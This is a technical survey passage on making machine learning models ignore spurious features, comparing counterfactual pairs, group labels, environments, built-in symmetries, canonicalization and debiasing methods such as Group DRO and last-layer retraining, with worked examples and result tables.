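The ranking is by how precisely a person has to specify the feature, which doesn't always match the amount of work required. A program that recolours digits takes a few minutes to write, whereas labelling the background of a million photographs could take months. Developers can often convert a more demanding kind of knowledge into a less demanding one. For example, they can use a recolouring program to make pairs, or use a colour label on every image to divide the data into environments in which colour predicts the answer to different degrees.

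### How far a few pairs go

No simple program can turn a photo of a cow in a pasture into one of the same cow on a beach. But a developer may be able to produce a few hundred pairs of images that show the same object against different backgrounds, by photographing each object in two places, pasting objects onto new backgrounds or using an image editor.

Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, tested how many pairs a model needs. In one of their datasets, every waterbird in the training images appeared over water and every landbird over land. After ordinary training, the model's accuracy was 37.9% on the combination of bird and background it handled worst (its worst-group accuracy). Adding 40 pairs showing the same bird on both backgrounds raised this to 83.9%, 124 pairs raised it to 86.3%, and 1,208 pairs only to 87.0%.

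They also reversed the task, so that the model had to name the background and ignore the bird. Pairs that isolate the bird raised worst-group accuracy from 62.7% to 86.7%. Both tasks used the same kind of images, but pairs made for one would have been harmful in the other, because they would have taught the model to ignore the feature it had to name.

Pairs help less when an editor can't change the feature without changing others. Surner and colleagues wanted a model to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities without relying on gender. They tried to use an image generator to change each person's gender but preserve identity and hair colour. Gender and hairstyle are linked in real photographs, so the edits tended to change both and left visible artefacts. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, still well below the 88.9% of an established method that uses group labels.

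In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025) say a collection of pairs needs coverage, meaning the pairs vary everything the model should ignore, and precision, meaning they don't also vary what the model should use. They tested coverage on images of cars in which both the background and a nearby object were spurious, always using 256 pairs in total.

| Pairs varying the background | Pairs varying the object | Worst-group accuracy |
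|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20.4% |
| 256 | None | 56.7% |
| None | 256 | 43.8% |
| 128 | 128 | 71.9% |

A mixture of both kinds of pairs did much better than pairs of one kind alone, even though the mixture had only half as many of that kind. A developer who knows about only one of the two features would have no reason to collect the mixture.

### Why labels for five features make 64 groups

Many methods use labels in place of pairs. A group label gives an example's class and the value of its spurious feature, such as "waterbird on land". With two classes and k features that each have two values, the number of groups is

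2 × 2ᵏ.

One feature makes 4 groups, two make 8 (as in the car images) and five make 64. The small size of some groups is a bigger problem than the number of groups. Suppose that the classes are equally common and that each of five features agrees with the class in 90% of examples, independently of the others. For a given class, the group where all five features disagree with it then contains 0.5 × 0.1⁵ of all examples, or five in a million. A method meant to do well on every group would have almost no examples of this one to learn from.

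Pairs scale better than groups as the number of features grows. If changing any one of five features never affects the output, whatever the values of the others, then changing all five in turn doesn't affect it either. So five kinds of pairs, one for each feature, can specify the same invariance as 64 groups, if each kind covers enough different inputs.

When the invariance is set for each task, any subset of the five features might be the right one, so there are 32 possible sets to ignore. The developer can reuse the feature labels, since a photograph's background doesn't change with the task, but has to form new groups whenever the class changes.

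*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that many correction methods need group labels for at least a representative subset of examples, and that such labels are rarely available in practice. The study generated them with an automatic tool, SpRAy, whose labels were considerably less accurate on some datasets than on one called Squares. Very unequal group sizes also increased the risk of picking up features that arose by chance.

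Labels that cover only some of the spurious features can also mislead. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) describes tests on images with two spurious features, only one of which was labeled. The methods that depended less on those labels were more robust to the two features together.

### Which way the cause runs

If each example is annotated with the feature's value, a developer can penalise a model for depending on the feature, without any pairs. But the right penalty depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input, which is the main result of Veitch and colleagues. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a feature Z if changing Z alone never changes f(X), its output for the text X. Nobody can check this in ordinary data, which contains only one version of each text, so they worked out what the definition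 implies for data that developers can collect.

A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only the part of the text that Z doesn't influence. Whether this unaffected part is statistically independent of Z depends on the causal structure.

Take the case where the label causes the text. A viewer likes or dislikes a film and writes a review to match, and the model has to recover the star rating while ignoring the film's genre. Suppose that half of the reviews are favourable, that 70% of the favourable ones are of comedies and that 70% of the unfavourable ones are of horror films. A perfect predictor that never uses genre will call 70% of the comedy reviews favourable but only 30% of the horror reviews. Its output is therefore correlated with genre, even though changing the genre would never change the output. Within the favourable reviews, however, its output is the same for both genres,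 and the same is true within the unfavourable ones. The right condition is

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y,

which means that the output is independent of the feature among examples with the same label Y.

In some tasks, the text causes the label. For example, readers look at a product review and decide whether to mark it as helpful, and the model has to predict their decision while ignoring whether the review is favourable. Suppose that half of the reviews are detailed and, independently, half are of books. Book reviews are favourable 80% of the time and other reviews 20%. Readers mark a review as helpful if it is detailed or about a book.

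A predictor that uses only the amount of detail is independent of sentiment overall, because detailed and brief reviews are each favourable half the time. But every brief review that readers found helpful is about a book, so 80% of those are favourable, compared with 50% of the detailed helpful ones. If the developer required independence among reviews with the same label, this predictor would fail despite never using sentiment. The right condition is the simpler one,

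f(X) ⊥ Z.

In this example, the label and the feature are correlated because they have a common cause, the type of product. Data selection can also correlate them, for instance if the dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If the text causes the label and selection is the only source of the correlation, the condition is again f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. This third result also requires the association to be "purely spurious", which means that someone who knew Z and the unaffected part of the text would learn nothing more about the label from the rest of the text.

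Veitch and colleagues turn each condition into a penalty using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. For a feature and a label with two values each, the penalties are

marginal = MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1))

conditional = MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 0)) + MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 1), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 1)).

The marginal penalty is zero when f(X) is independent of Z, and the conditional penalty is zero when f(X) is independent of Z given Y. The developer multiplies the suitable penalty by a chosen weight and adds it to the training error. A zero penalty is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance.

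They tested this in 2021 on BERT, a language model now long outdated. In an artificial test, they attached one of two meaningless endings to common words such as "the" in Amazon clothing reviews, so that the ending correlated with the star rating. Here the label causes the text, so the conditional penalty is the right one. It reduced the share of reviews whose predicted label changed with the ending to 1.4%. The marginal penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, and strong versions of it badly damaged accuracy.

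They then ran two tasks on real reviews, with sentiment as the spurious feature. The models had to predict whether readers found a review helpful, where the text causes the label, and whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, where the type of product causes the text. They changed the sentiment by swapping favourable and unfavourable adjectives. In both tasks, the matching penalty made the model less sensitive to the swaps. In the clothing task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive than using no penalty did. A developer who wants one model to ignore sentiment in both tasks would therefore need a different penalty for each, even though the feature and its labels are the same.

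The matching penalty also helped when the correlation between the label and sentiment changed. In training, the binary label and sentiment agreed in 30% of reviews. When they agreed in 80% of reviews, the model without a penalty did worse than guessing at predicting helpfulness. The models with the matching penalty did better on such shifted data but lost some accuracy on data like the training set.

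Even a correct specification can discard useful evidence. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an input that equals 1 only when the label and the feature are both 1. An input of 1 therefore proves that the label is 1, in every setting. But because the feature influences this input, a counterfactually invariant predictor must make the same prediction whatever the input is.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) extends the definition from text classification to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In that setting, Z might be the length of the answer.

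### When environments carry enough information

A developer who can't name or label the spurious feature may still know where each example came from, and can then divide the data by source. This helps only if the strength of the spurious correlation differs between sources.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, work out how much difference is needed in a linear model with normally distributed data. They measure the difference between environments by a number γ, which is zero when the spurious features relate to the stable ones in the same way everywhere. In one version of the model, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

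k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where d is the number of dimensions in the data, k is the number of stable ones and |E| is the number of environments. Halving γ therefore quadruples the number of examples needed. When γ is zero, no number is enough. The formula also assumes that the environments vary every spurious direction, which is the same coverage requirement that applies to pairs.

The experiments on artificial data fit this. With γ at 0.1, only 20% of the features the algorithm selected were stable, about the same as random selection. With γ at 0.6, all of them were stable. For most developers, data from a few hospitals with very different practices is more useful than data from many similar ones.

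Having enough information doesn't guarantee that an algorithm can use it. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which the environments determine the stable feature but, if a particular assumption about computational difficulty is true, no fast algorithm can find it. These problems are worst cases, and the paper lists common situations in which fast methods work. On artificial data designed to be hard, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as trying every combination of features.

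If a developer has no ready-made environments, metadata such as the time or place of a photograph can sometimes replace them. Lin and colleagues train one part of a model to divide the data using metadata, and another part to find features that remain stable under the division. They prove that two conditions are sufficient for this, and nearly the same result shows that both are necessary:

- Once the stable features are known, the metadata must add nothing about the label.
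- For every spurious feature, some division based on the metadata must change how well that feature predicts the label.

In a test on photographs of faces, the task was to detect smiling, and gender was the spurious feature. The algorithm had no gender labels, but it had other annotations, such as whether the person looked young or wore glasses. With one annotation, accuracy in the worst test setting was 47.6%, the same as with ordinary training. It was 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimization, using environments based on gender, scored 75.0%.

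Adding metadata doesn't always help, because some of it may break the first condition. In a test of identifying land cover in Africa after training on other continents, using location as the metadata gave 66.1% accuracy and using climate gave 62.5%, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. Lin and colleagues say climate did worse than location because climate is itself evidence about land cover. A developer therefore needs to know something about how the metadata relate to the label, even without knowing what the spurious feature is.

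Two later papers extend these guarantees. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) shows how to build a reward model that is counterfactually invariant to a surrogate, a recorded variable that affects the hidden spurious features. The surrogate has to affect every spurious feature the developer wants to remove. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that, for the causal models it studies, ordinary data plus two auxiliary environments determine the answers to all counterfactual questions. For these models, environments can in principle provide the same information as counterfactual pairs.

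### A name or a few examples

Naming a feature takes almost no work, but it only helps if the model can connect the name to the right property of the input. In the feature-strength experiments, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt specifying which feature to classify by. This moved the fine-tuned models towards the named feature in the large majority of cases, but it barely affected the probes that averaged the representation over the whole passage. The added sentence changed the model's answer but had little effect on how the model represented the passage.

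A person can also name what should matter, which may be easier when the list of things to ignore is long or unknown. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) does this for reward models with altered answers in which one relevant attribute has changed. Under its assumptions, the bound on the model's error depends on the number of relevant attributes, not the number of spurious ones. One assumption is that changing a relevant attribute leaves the spurious ones unchanged, so the alterations must be as precise as those in counterfactual pairs.

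A few examples of the task can also identify the right feature, but only if they include cases where the features conflict. In the original training data for the coloured digits, colour predicts the label correctly on most images where colour and shape conflict, so more examples from there would favour the wrong feature. In the test data, shape predicts the label correctly on 270 of the 280 such images. A few labelled images from the conditions where the model will be used would therefore be better evidence than thousands more from the training environments.

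Even this kind of evidence may not make a model ignore a strong feature. In the language-model experiments, the researchers added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the feature they wanted the model to learn. If the original data contained only Spanish code and English prose, for example, they could add English code labelled "code". The classifier then labelled the remaining combination correctly for 69% of feature pairs. It consistently failed when the intended feature was much weaker than the one to be ignored, and most of these failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying.

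## Building in invariance to a known transformation

A short program can make some irrelevant changes, such as rotating a photograph, reordering a list or swapping one ink colour for another, so the developer can generate every version of an input that the model should treat alike. Mathematicians call this set of versions the input's orbit. For example, a photograph that may arrive in any of four quarter turns has an orbit of four versions. The exact guarantees below assume that the transformations form a group, which means that applying any two in a row has the same effect as applying a single one in the set, and each has an inverse in the set that undoes it. Rotations and reorderings qualify, but blurring doesn't, because nothing fully undoes it.

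### Four methods on a model with two inputs

Take a linear model with two inputs,

f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

whose answer should not depend on the order of the inputs. Suppose the training data contain just two examples with noisy answers: 1.2 for (1, 0) and 0.8 for (0, 1). Ordinary training sets w₁ to 1.2 and w₂ to 0.8, so the model's answer changes when the inputs swap places.

An invariant architecture has no setting of its weights that could distinguish the two orders. Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, write the requirement for a linear model with weights W as WG = 0. Here G is the identity matrix minus the matrix that carries out the transformation. For a swap of two inputs,

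WG = (w₁ − w₂, w₂ − w₁),

which is zero only if w₁ = w₂. The model therefore has one shared weight, and the best fit to the two examples is 1.0. The invariance holds for any value of that weight, so it holds before training and on inputs unlike the training data. A nonlinear network can get the same property by applying one function to every input and adding up the results.

Averaging leaves the model as it is, runs it on every version of the input and takes the mean of the N answers:

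f̄(x) = (f(g₁x) + … + f(g_N x)) / N.

This is also exact, because transforming x only changes the order in which the same N answers enter the sum.

Data augmentation adds transformed copies to the training data, with their answers unchanged. Each order of the inputs then appears once with the answer 1.2 and once with 0.8, so the best value for both weights is 1.0. But nothing forces the weights to be equal. If each training step closes a tenth of the gap between them, a gap of 0.4 is still about 0.14 after ten steps. If the developer adds only the swapped copy of the second example, the best weights are 1.0 and 0.8. A related method penalises differences between the outputs. Adding λ(w₁ − w₂)² to the total squared error leaves a gap of 0.4 / (1 + 2λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero.

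Canonicalization converts each input to a standard form before the model receives it, for example by putting the larger number first. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both become (1, 0), so the model gives the same answer for both even if its weights for the two positions differ.

| Method | Answer for (1, 0) | Answer for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Shared weight | 1.00 | 1.00 |
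| Averaging both orders | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full augmentation, after ten more steps | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Full augmentation, at the optimum | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Penalty with λ = 10 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Sorting, then the ordinary model | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The last row shows that an invariant answer can still be poor. Training on sorted inputs would correct it to 1.0. Sorting also lets the model compute the difference between the larger and smaller numbers. This difference doesn't depend on order, but a linear model with a shared weight can't represent it.

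Averaging and canonicalization work outside the model, so a developer can use them for one task and skip them for another. An invariance built into the architecture or learned from augmented data is the same for every task, unless the network has an extra input that selects the symmetry.

### How close augmentation gets

Duan and Montúfar studied deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights with no nonlinear step between them. They prove that the built-in constraint and augmentation share the same optimum if training minimises squared error, the transformation preserves lengths (as rearranging pixels does) and the data include every version of every example. The penalty's solution moves smoothly towards that optimum as λ grows, but reaches it only in the limit.

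They tested this on 1,000 handwritten digits, which the model had to classify after any number of quarter turns. They left out the nines, since an upside-down 9 looks like a 6. In effect, the constrained model averaged each set of four pixels that rotate into one another, which reduced its 196 inputs to 49. It reached about the same accuracy as the augmented model after a similar number of passes through the data, but the augmented model needed four times as many images and about four times as many parameters. The part of the weights that broke the symmetry first grew and then fell towards zero under augmentation, but levelled off above zero under the penalty.

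The result doesn't fully carry over to nonlinear networks. When Duan and Montúfar trained two-layer nonlinear networks on all four rotations, the outputs still varied with the rotation, though less with 5,000 original images than with 1,000, and less in networks with a narrow middle layer. They also prove that a common type of two-layer network becomes exactly invariant under full augmentation in an idealised limit of infinite width, so nonlinearity doesn't make the leftover variation inevitable.

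Augmentation also leaves much of the variation inside larger image models. In *SEIS* (2026), training with shifted, rotated and stretched images raised the invariance score of a classifier's deepest layer from about 0.28 to 0.41, but the layers kept their equivariant structure, meaning they still encoded how the image had changed. Training data can sometimes provide the variety without augmentation. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) found that networks modelling turbulent flow made smaller equivariance errors as the number of training samples grew, with or without added rotations. The effect was weaker near a wall, where the flow presumably varies more with direction.

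In *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, Karim and Chlon (2026) measured what remains in the worst case. A world model predicts what will follow from an action. A robot's commands can specify absolute joint positions or offsets from its current position, and if the current position is known, either version can be computed from the other. Karim and Chlon trained a predictor on one version, on both, and on both with a penalty for disagreement. They then tested how well it picked the right action from 32 candidates and scored the similarity of its predictions for the two versions from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

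| Training | Right action, original version | Right action, other version | Worst-case agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 53.1% | 15.4% | −0.178 |
| Both versions | 44.3% | 40.1% | 0.779 |
| Both versions with a strong penalty | 41.1% | 41.1% | 0.995 |

Training on both versions produced most of the average improvement, and the penalty mainly fixed the rare inputs on which the predictions still diverged. Neither recovered the original 53.1%, so this invariance made the model worse on that measure. On a second robot, worst-case agreement was still negative after training on both versions. The penalty raised it, but only to 0.139 by the second step of a longer prediction. The experiments used small predictors and three random seeds, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

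### When averaging is too expensive or unsafe

Averaging takes little compute for two ways of writing a command or four quarter turns, but a list of 100 items has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ orders. The developer can instead average over a random sample of K versions. Random variation in the answer shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many runs. Karim and Chlon calculate that reducing typical variation to a negligible level this way could take around 10¹⁴ runs for a single prediction. For large orbits, building the symmetry into the architecture or sorting the input is far more practical.

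Whether averaging predictions is safe depends on the kind of output. If the outputs are probabilities, the log loss of their average is never worse than the average of their log losses. Karim and Chlon show that this guarantee fails when the output is a direction. Suppose one version of the input gives exactly the right direction, while two others give nearly the opposite direction, one tilted slightly up and the other slightly down. The tilts cancel, so the average points exactly the wrong way and is worse than all three predictions. Training on all versions avoids this problem because it averages the errors rather than the predictions.

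### What a correct symmetry gains

The appendix to Karim and Chlon's paper contains a clean test of the benefit. The model receives a list of random numbers and must determine whether the median is above 0, the standard deviation above 0.8 and the range above 2. None of these statistics depends on the order of the list.

| Numbers in the list | Training examples | Unconstrained model | Invariant model |
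|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 0.858 | 0.979 |
| 8 | 100,000 | 0.968 | 0.995 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 0.756 | 0.974 |
| 16 | 100,000 | 0.918 | 0.994 |
| 32 | 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.978 |
| 32 | 100,000 | 0.810 | 0.993 |

At every list length, the invariant model did better with 1,000 examples than the unconstrained one did with 100,000. The gap shrank with more data and grew with list length. With eight numbers and 1,000 examples, the unconstrained model's predicted probabilities differed by 0.141 on average from their mean over reorderings of the same list. With 100,000 examples, the average difference was 0.024.

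This is close to the best case for a built-in symmetry, because the symmetry holds exactly for the target and the data are artificial. Karim and Chlon don't describe the design of the invariant model. If it sorts its inputs, the median and range can be read from fixed positions, which would make the task easier in addition to the invariance. They also don't test a model trained with augmentation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain augmentation could have achieved.

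If the transformation matters to the task, invariance to it discards information the task needs. Karim and Chlon show that an invariant predictor can do no better than one that receives only the least informative version of the input. They considered treating two cameras on a robot as interchangeable, but the model ranked the true outcome 6.6th on average with one camera's images and 23.3rd with the other's. They rejected three of their four candidate transformations for reasons like this, and recommend first checking that each version predicts the answer equally well on its own.

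Real data often obey a symmetry only approximately, for instance because measurements are biased. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) notes that strictly enforcing the symmetry can then hurt both training and accuracy, and that a model with only a bias towards it may fit better. Augmentation does not guarantee exact invariance, which can be an advantage in such cases.

### Why column order cost one model 15 points

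*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where enforcing a real symmetry did harm. These models read a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Reordering the table's columns shouldn't change the predictions, but the accuracy of one model, TabPFNv2, varied by 8 points on one dataset between the best and worst column orders.

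TabICLv1, another of these models, marks the position of each column with a positional encoding. Biloš and colleagues removed the encoding from the finished model, which made it exactly invariant to column order. Mean accuracy over 49 datasets fell from 85.1% to 69.7%, and accuracy fell by more than 5 points on 27 of them.

Most of that loss came from removing a part the trained model had learned to depend on. When Biloš and colleagues trained the model from scratch without the encoding, accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 82.9% when they trained it with the encoding. Making the model also ignore the order of the classes reduced accuracy to 80.3%.

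TabICLv1 needed the encoding because it compresses each row into a single vector before comparing rows. The model should ignore a reordering of columns that applies to the whole table at once. But without column positions, it can also give two rows the same vector if they contain the same values in different columns and those columns have similar distributions. In the balance-scale dataset, each row gives the weights and distances on the two sides of a balance, and the label is the direction it tips. Exchanging the two sides reverses the answer, but without the encoding, the model can't tell the original row from the exchanged one, and its accuracy fell from 98.7% to 49.3%.

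For a smaller example, suppose a row has three yes-or-no columns and the label equals the first column. A model that receives only the number of yeses can be right on at most 6 of the 8 possible rows, or 75%, however much it trains. It can be right on both rows whose columns all match, on two of the three rows with one yes, and on two of the three rows with two.

Narrower invariances barely reduce performance. Biloš and colleagues made TabICLv2 ignore circular shifts of the columns, and it lost at most 0.2 points. They made TabPFNv2 ignore rearrangements that kept its pairs of columns together, and it lost nothing. Both models have a second mechanism for telling columns apart. When they disabled both mechanisms in TabICLv2, it lost 50 points on a dataset designed to expose a failure to tell columns apart.

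Full column invariance doesn't have to hurt performance much either. Mitra, a model that treats every column alike by design, scored 86.0%, compared with 85.4% for TabPFNv2 and 86.4% for TabICLv2. It also scored about 96% on balance-scale. Biloš and colleagues think it succeeds because it brings in the labels early and doesn't compress each row into one vector. A developer who wants an exact symmetry should therefore choose an architecture designed for it and train with that symmetry from the start.

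### Adding an invariance to a finished model

Canonicalization can add an invariance without retraining, if something can recognise the standard form. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, use large pretrained image models for this. Their method, FoCal, generates transformed versions of an image, such as eight rotations, and gives each one a score E that is lower for more typical images. The existing classifier f then receives the version with the lowest score:

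t* = the transformation t that minimises E(t(x)); answer = f(t*(x)).

A rotated copy of the image produces the same eight candidates, so the same one is selected, and neither f nor the scoring model has to be invariant. The guarantee is exact only if the transformations are reversible, the search covers all of them and there is a rule for breaking ties.

The score combines two measures. The first is how clearly the image belongs to some category, according to CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions. The second is how well Stable Diffusion, an image generator, can predict noise added to the image, which it does better for typical images. It is impossible to try every version of a continuous change such as a colour shift, but a search algorithm usually finds a good candidate in 50 to 100 tries.

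Using only the CLIP score, Singhal and colleagues tested three existing classifiers on ImageNet images, both upright and rotated at random by a multiple of 45 degrees.

| Classifier | Upright, without FoCal | Upright, with FoCal | Rotated, without FoCal | Rotated, with FoCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 73.3% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 62.4% |
| ViT | 79.4% | 72.7% | 58.8% | 71.2% |
| CLIP | 77.1% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 73.9% |

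FoCal helps on rotated images but lowers accuracy on upright ones, because it sometimes turns an upright image the wrong way. Based on these figures, using it on every image raises ResNet50's overall accuracy only if at least 40% of the images are randomly rotated. For CLIP, the threshold is about 22%. A service that receives mostly upright photographs would do better to leave FoCal off, or to run it only on images that look rotated.

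Choosing one good version of an image can work much better than averaging over all of them. On rotated images from CIFAR-10, CLIP scored 65.4% by itself, 82.8% when averaging its answers over different rotations and 93.7% with FoCal, which discards the awkward views that averaging includes. In a preliminary test with a small network, FoCal scored about the same as rotation augmentation (72.1% and 72.0%), and the two together scored 73.2%.

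The method needs extra computation for every input. Scoring each of eight rotations with CLIP and five steps of the image generator takes about 56 times as much computation as a single CLIP prediction. Using the CLIP score alone, as in the ImageNet test, takes about 8 times as much, or roughly half a second per image on the researchers' hardware. Changing the viewpoint in three dimensions took 13.3 seconds, because another model first had to construct the object from the picture.

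The guarantee also doesn't cover changes of viewpoint, since a photograph of the back of a truck doesn't show the front and the generator has to invent it. FoCal still raised accuracy on the hardest viewpoints from 12% to 62%, on a collection that the researchers had filtered for clear labels. Even when a change is reversible, the most typical version isn't always the true one. FoCal's median error in recovering the colour of the lighting was 6.4 degrees, compared with 1.3 for a specialised method.

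FoCal also can't decide which transformation to search over, so the developer has to choose it for each use.

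## Removing reliance on a feature identified by labels or environments

When no program can generate the other versions of an input, a developer can still use group labels or data divided into environments. Unlike sorting a list, training methods that use this information don't give exact guarantees, so the evidence for them comes mostly from tests.

### Giving every group the same weight

Suppose a developer has 1,000 microscope images of tissue from two hospitals and wants a model to detect breast cancer. Images from one hospital have a pink cast, those from the other have a purple cast, and nearly all the images showing cancer are purple. The group sizes below come from a dataset in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

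| Group | Images | Weight per image | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, pink | 490 | 0.51 | 250 |
| Healthy, purple | 10 | 25 | 250 |
| Cancer, pink | 10 | 25 | 250 |
| Cancer, purple | 490 | 0.51 | 250 |

To rebalance the groups, the developer multiplies each image's loss (its contribution to the training error) by n / (G n_g), where n is the number of images, G the number of groups and n_g the number of images in that image's group. A rule based on the colour cast has 98% accuracy without the weights but only 50% with them. A rule based on the tissue that is right 90% of the time in every group has 90% accuracy either way, so it scores below the colour rule without the weights and above it with them.

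The drawback is that 20 images now carry half the weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², the weighted dataset is equivalent to about 78 equally weighted images. The developer could instead keep ten images from each group, but that would discard 960 of the 1,000.

Reweighting can also fail completely in a large network. The network can learn the colour rule and memorise the 20 exceptions, which brings the loss in every group so close to zero that multiplying it by 25 makes little difference. In the reproducibility study, a network trained on 800 of these images without any weights reached 100% training accuracy in all four groups, but its accuracy on new images was 9.2% in the worst group.

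### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, give the objective as

min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y) | group g],

where θ stands for the network's weights and ℓ for the loss. In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups at once but gives more weight to groups whose recent loss was high. If the network keeps missing the pink cancers, their influence grows until it stops missing them.

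Memorisation is a problem here too, because the network can bring the worst group's training loss to zero without learning anything about tissue. Users of Group DRO therefore stop training early and apply strong weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero. They can also add C / √n_g to each group's loss, where C is a chosen constant, which makes training focus more on small groups. With 8 training images in one group and 392 in another, the term added for the small group is seven times as large.

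### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that an ordinarily trained network already detects the right features but its last layer gives them too little weight. The developer freezes the earlier layers and retrains the last one on a dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. Since the earlier layers don't change, each task can have its own last layer that ignores different features.

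The balanced set should consist of images the network hasn't seen. The reproducibility study had no spare images, so it used eight per group from the training data. The network already classified almost all of these correctly, which left little to learn, and worst-group accuracy on one hair-colour dataset fell from 38.2% to 35.8%. For pictures of ovarian follicles, each group had 93 images, and the network had classified only 81.6% of them correctly beforehand. Worst-group accuracy on that dataset rose from 48.1% to 70.8%.

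Results on larger benchmarks support the same conclusion. For recognising blond hair in CelebA's celebrity photographs, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 80.7% for last-layer retraining on training images. Ye and colleagues list 88.3% when the retraining uses half of the validation set.

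### Removing the feature's direction

A developer can also try to erase the feature from the representation. This assumes that the network encodes the feature along one direction v in the space of its internal numbers. If v has length 1 and z is the average representation of images without the feature, the projection

h(x) = x − v(v · (x − z))

gives every image the same value along v as that average image. P-ClArC, one of the methods in the reproducibility study, inserts this step between two layers and then, if necessary, retrains the layers after it. The earlier layers must stay frozen, or the network could learn to encode the feature along a new direction.

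Suppose a purple cast adds a vector v to the representation and cancer adds a vector c. Among the 1,000 images, 98% of the purple ones show cancer and 2% of the pink ones do, so the average purple image minus the average pink image is v + 0.96c. Erasing that direction would also erase much of the evidence of cancer. Among healthy images alone, the difference is v, but the training set has only eight healthy purple images from which to estimate it.

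P-ClArC treats all classes alike, even though a feature that is spurious for one class may be good evidence for another. A related method, RR-ClArC, leaves the representation alone and adds a penalty to the training loss,

λ (∇f · v)²,

where ∇f is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the representation. The penalty grows when moving a little along v changes the output, and the developer can apply it to some classes and not others.

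LEACE (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) makes the smallest change to the representation that prevents any linear classifier from recovering the feature. Later layers are nonlinear, so they may still recover it. If the feature correlates with the label, erasing it can also remove some information about the label. Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) projects unwanted directions out of a language model's representations during fine-tuning, so that fine-tuning can't rely on them, and removes the projection afterwards.

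### Results when exceptions are rare

The reproducibility study compared these methods on nine small image datasets, applying each to the same already biased networks. It also tested counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), in which an image generator alters each picture until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the altered picture is added to the training data with its original label. The table gives averages over the nine datasets. Methods that need group labels were given correct ones.

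| Method | Mean accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy | Datasets where the worst group improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% | |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 68.8% | 35.8% | 8 of 9 |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 8 of 9 |
| Projection (P-ClArC) | 75.2% | 47.9% | 9 of 9 |
| Gradient penalty (RR-ClArC) | 78.9% | 60.5% | 9 of 9 |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 8 of 9 |

The ranking should be discounted somewhat. Sidney Bender, who co-wrote the study, also devised CFKD. The teacher in these experiments was a model trained on balanced data, so CFKD benefited from many minority examples that the other methods lacked. DFR was tested without the unseen images it is meant to use, and Group DRO, which normally trains a network from the start, was used to repair one that had already memorised the exceptions. CFKD also lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2% on one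 version of the tissue dataset, and inspecting the altered images didn't reveal why.

Choosing the settings was at least as hard as correcting the model. Except in the follicle data, the validation set held only two images from each minority group. A model that is right on a quarter of such images has a 1 in 16 chance of getting both right, so if 100 settings each produced a model like that, about six would get both right by chance. In one test of P-ClArC, projecting after the first layer scored best on the validation images, but projecting after the sixth scored best on the test set. RR-ClArC was affected most, because it has many settings and small changes to them altered the results drastically.

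P-ClArC therefore seems a sensible first method to try for a developer with only a few minority examples. It improved both measures on every dataset, and the final retraining usually took a minute or two. RR-ClArC can do better, but a developer could rely on it only with enough minority examples to tune it.

### How many group labels the methods need

The small datasets make it possible to count labels exactly. Each had 800 training and 200 validation images, apart from the follicles.

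| Method | Group labels for the correction | Group labels for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 800 | 200 |
| Last-layer retraining | 32 | 200 |
| Projection or gradient penalty | Up to 400, from one class | 200 |
| CFKD | None, but 3,200 judgements of altered images | None, but 800 judgements of altered images |

The figure of 32 understates the work that last-layer retraining requires, because someone has to find the eight exceptions among a class's 400 images. Finding all eight by looking through the images in random order means checking 356 of them on average.

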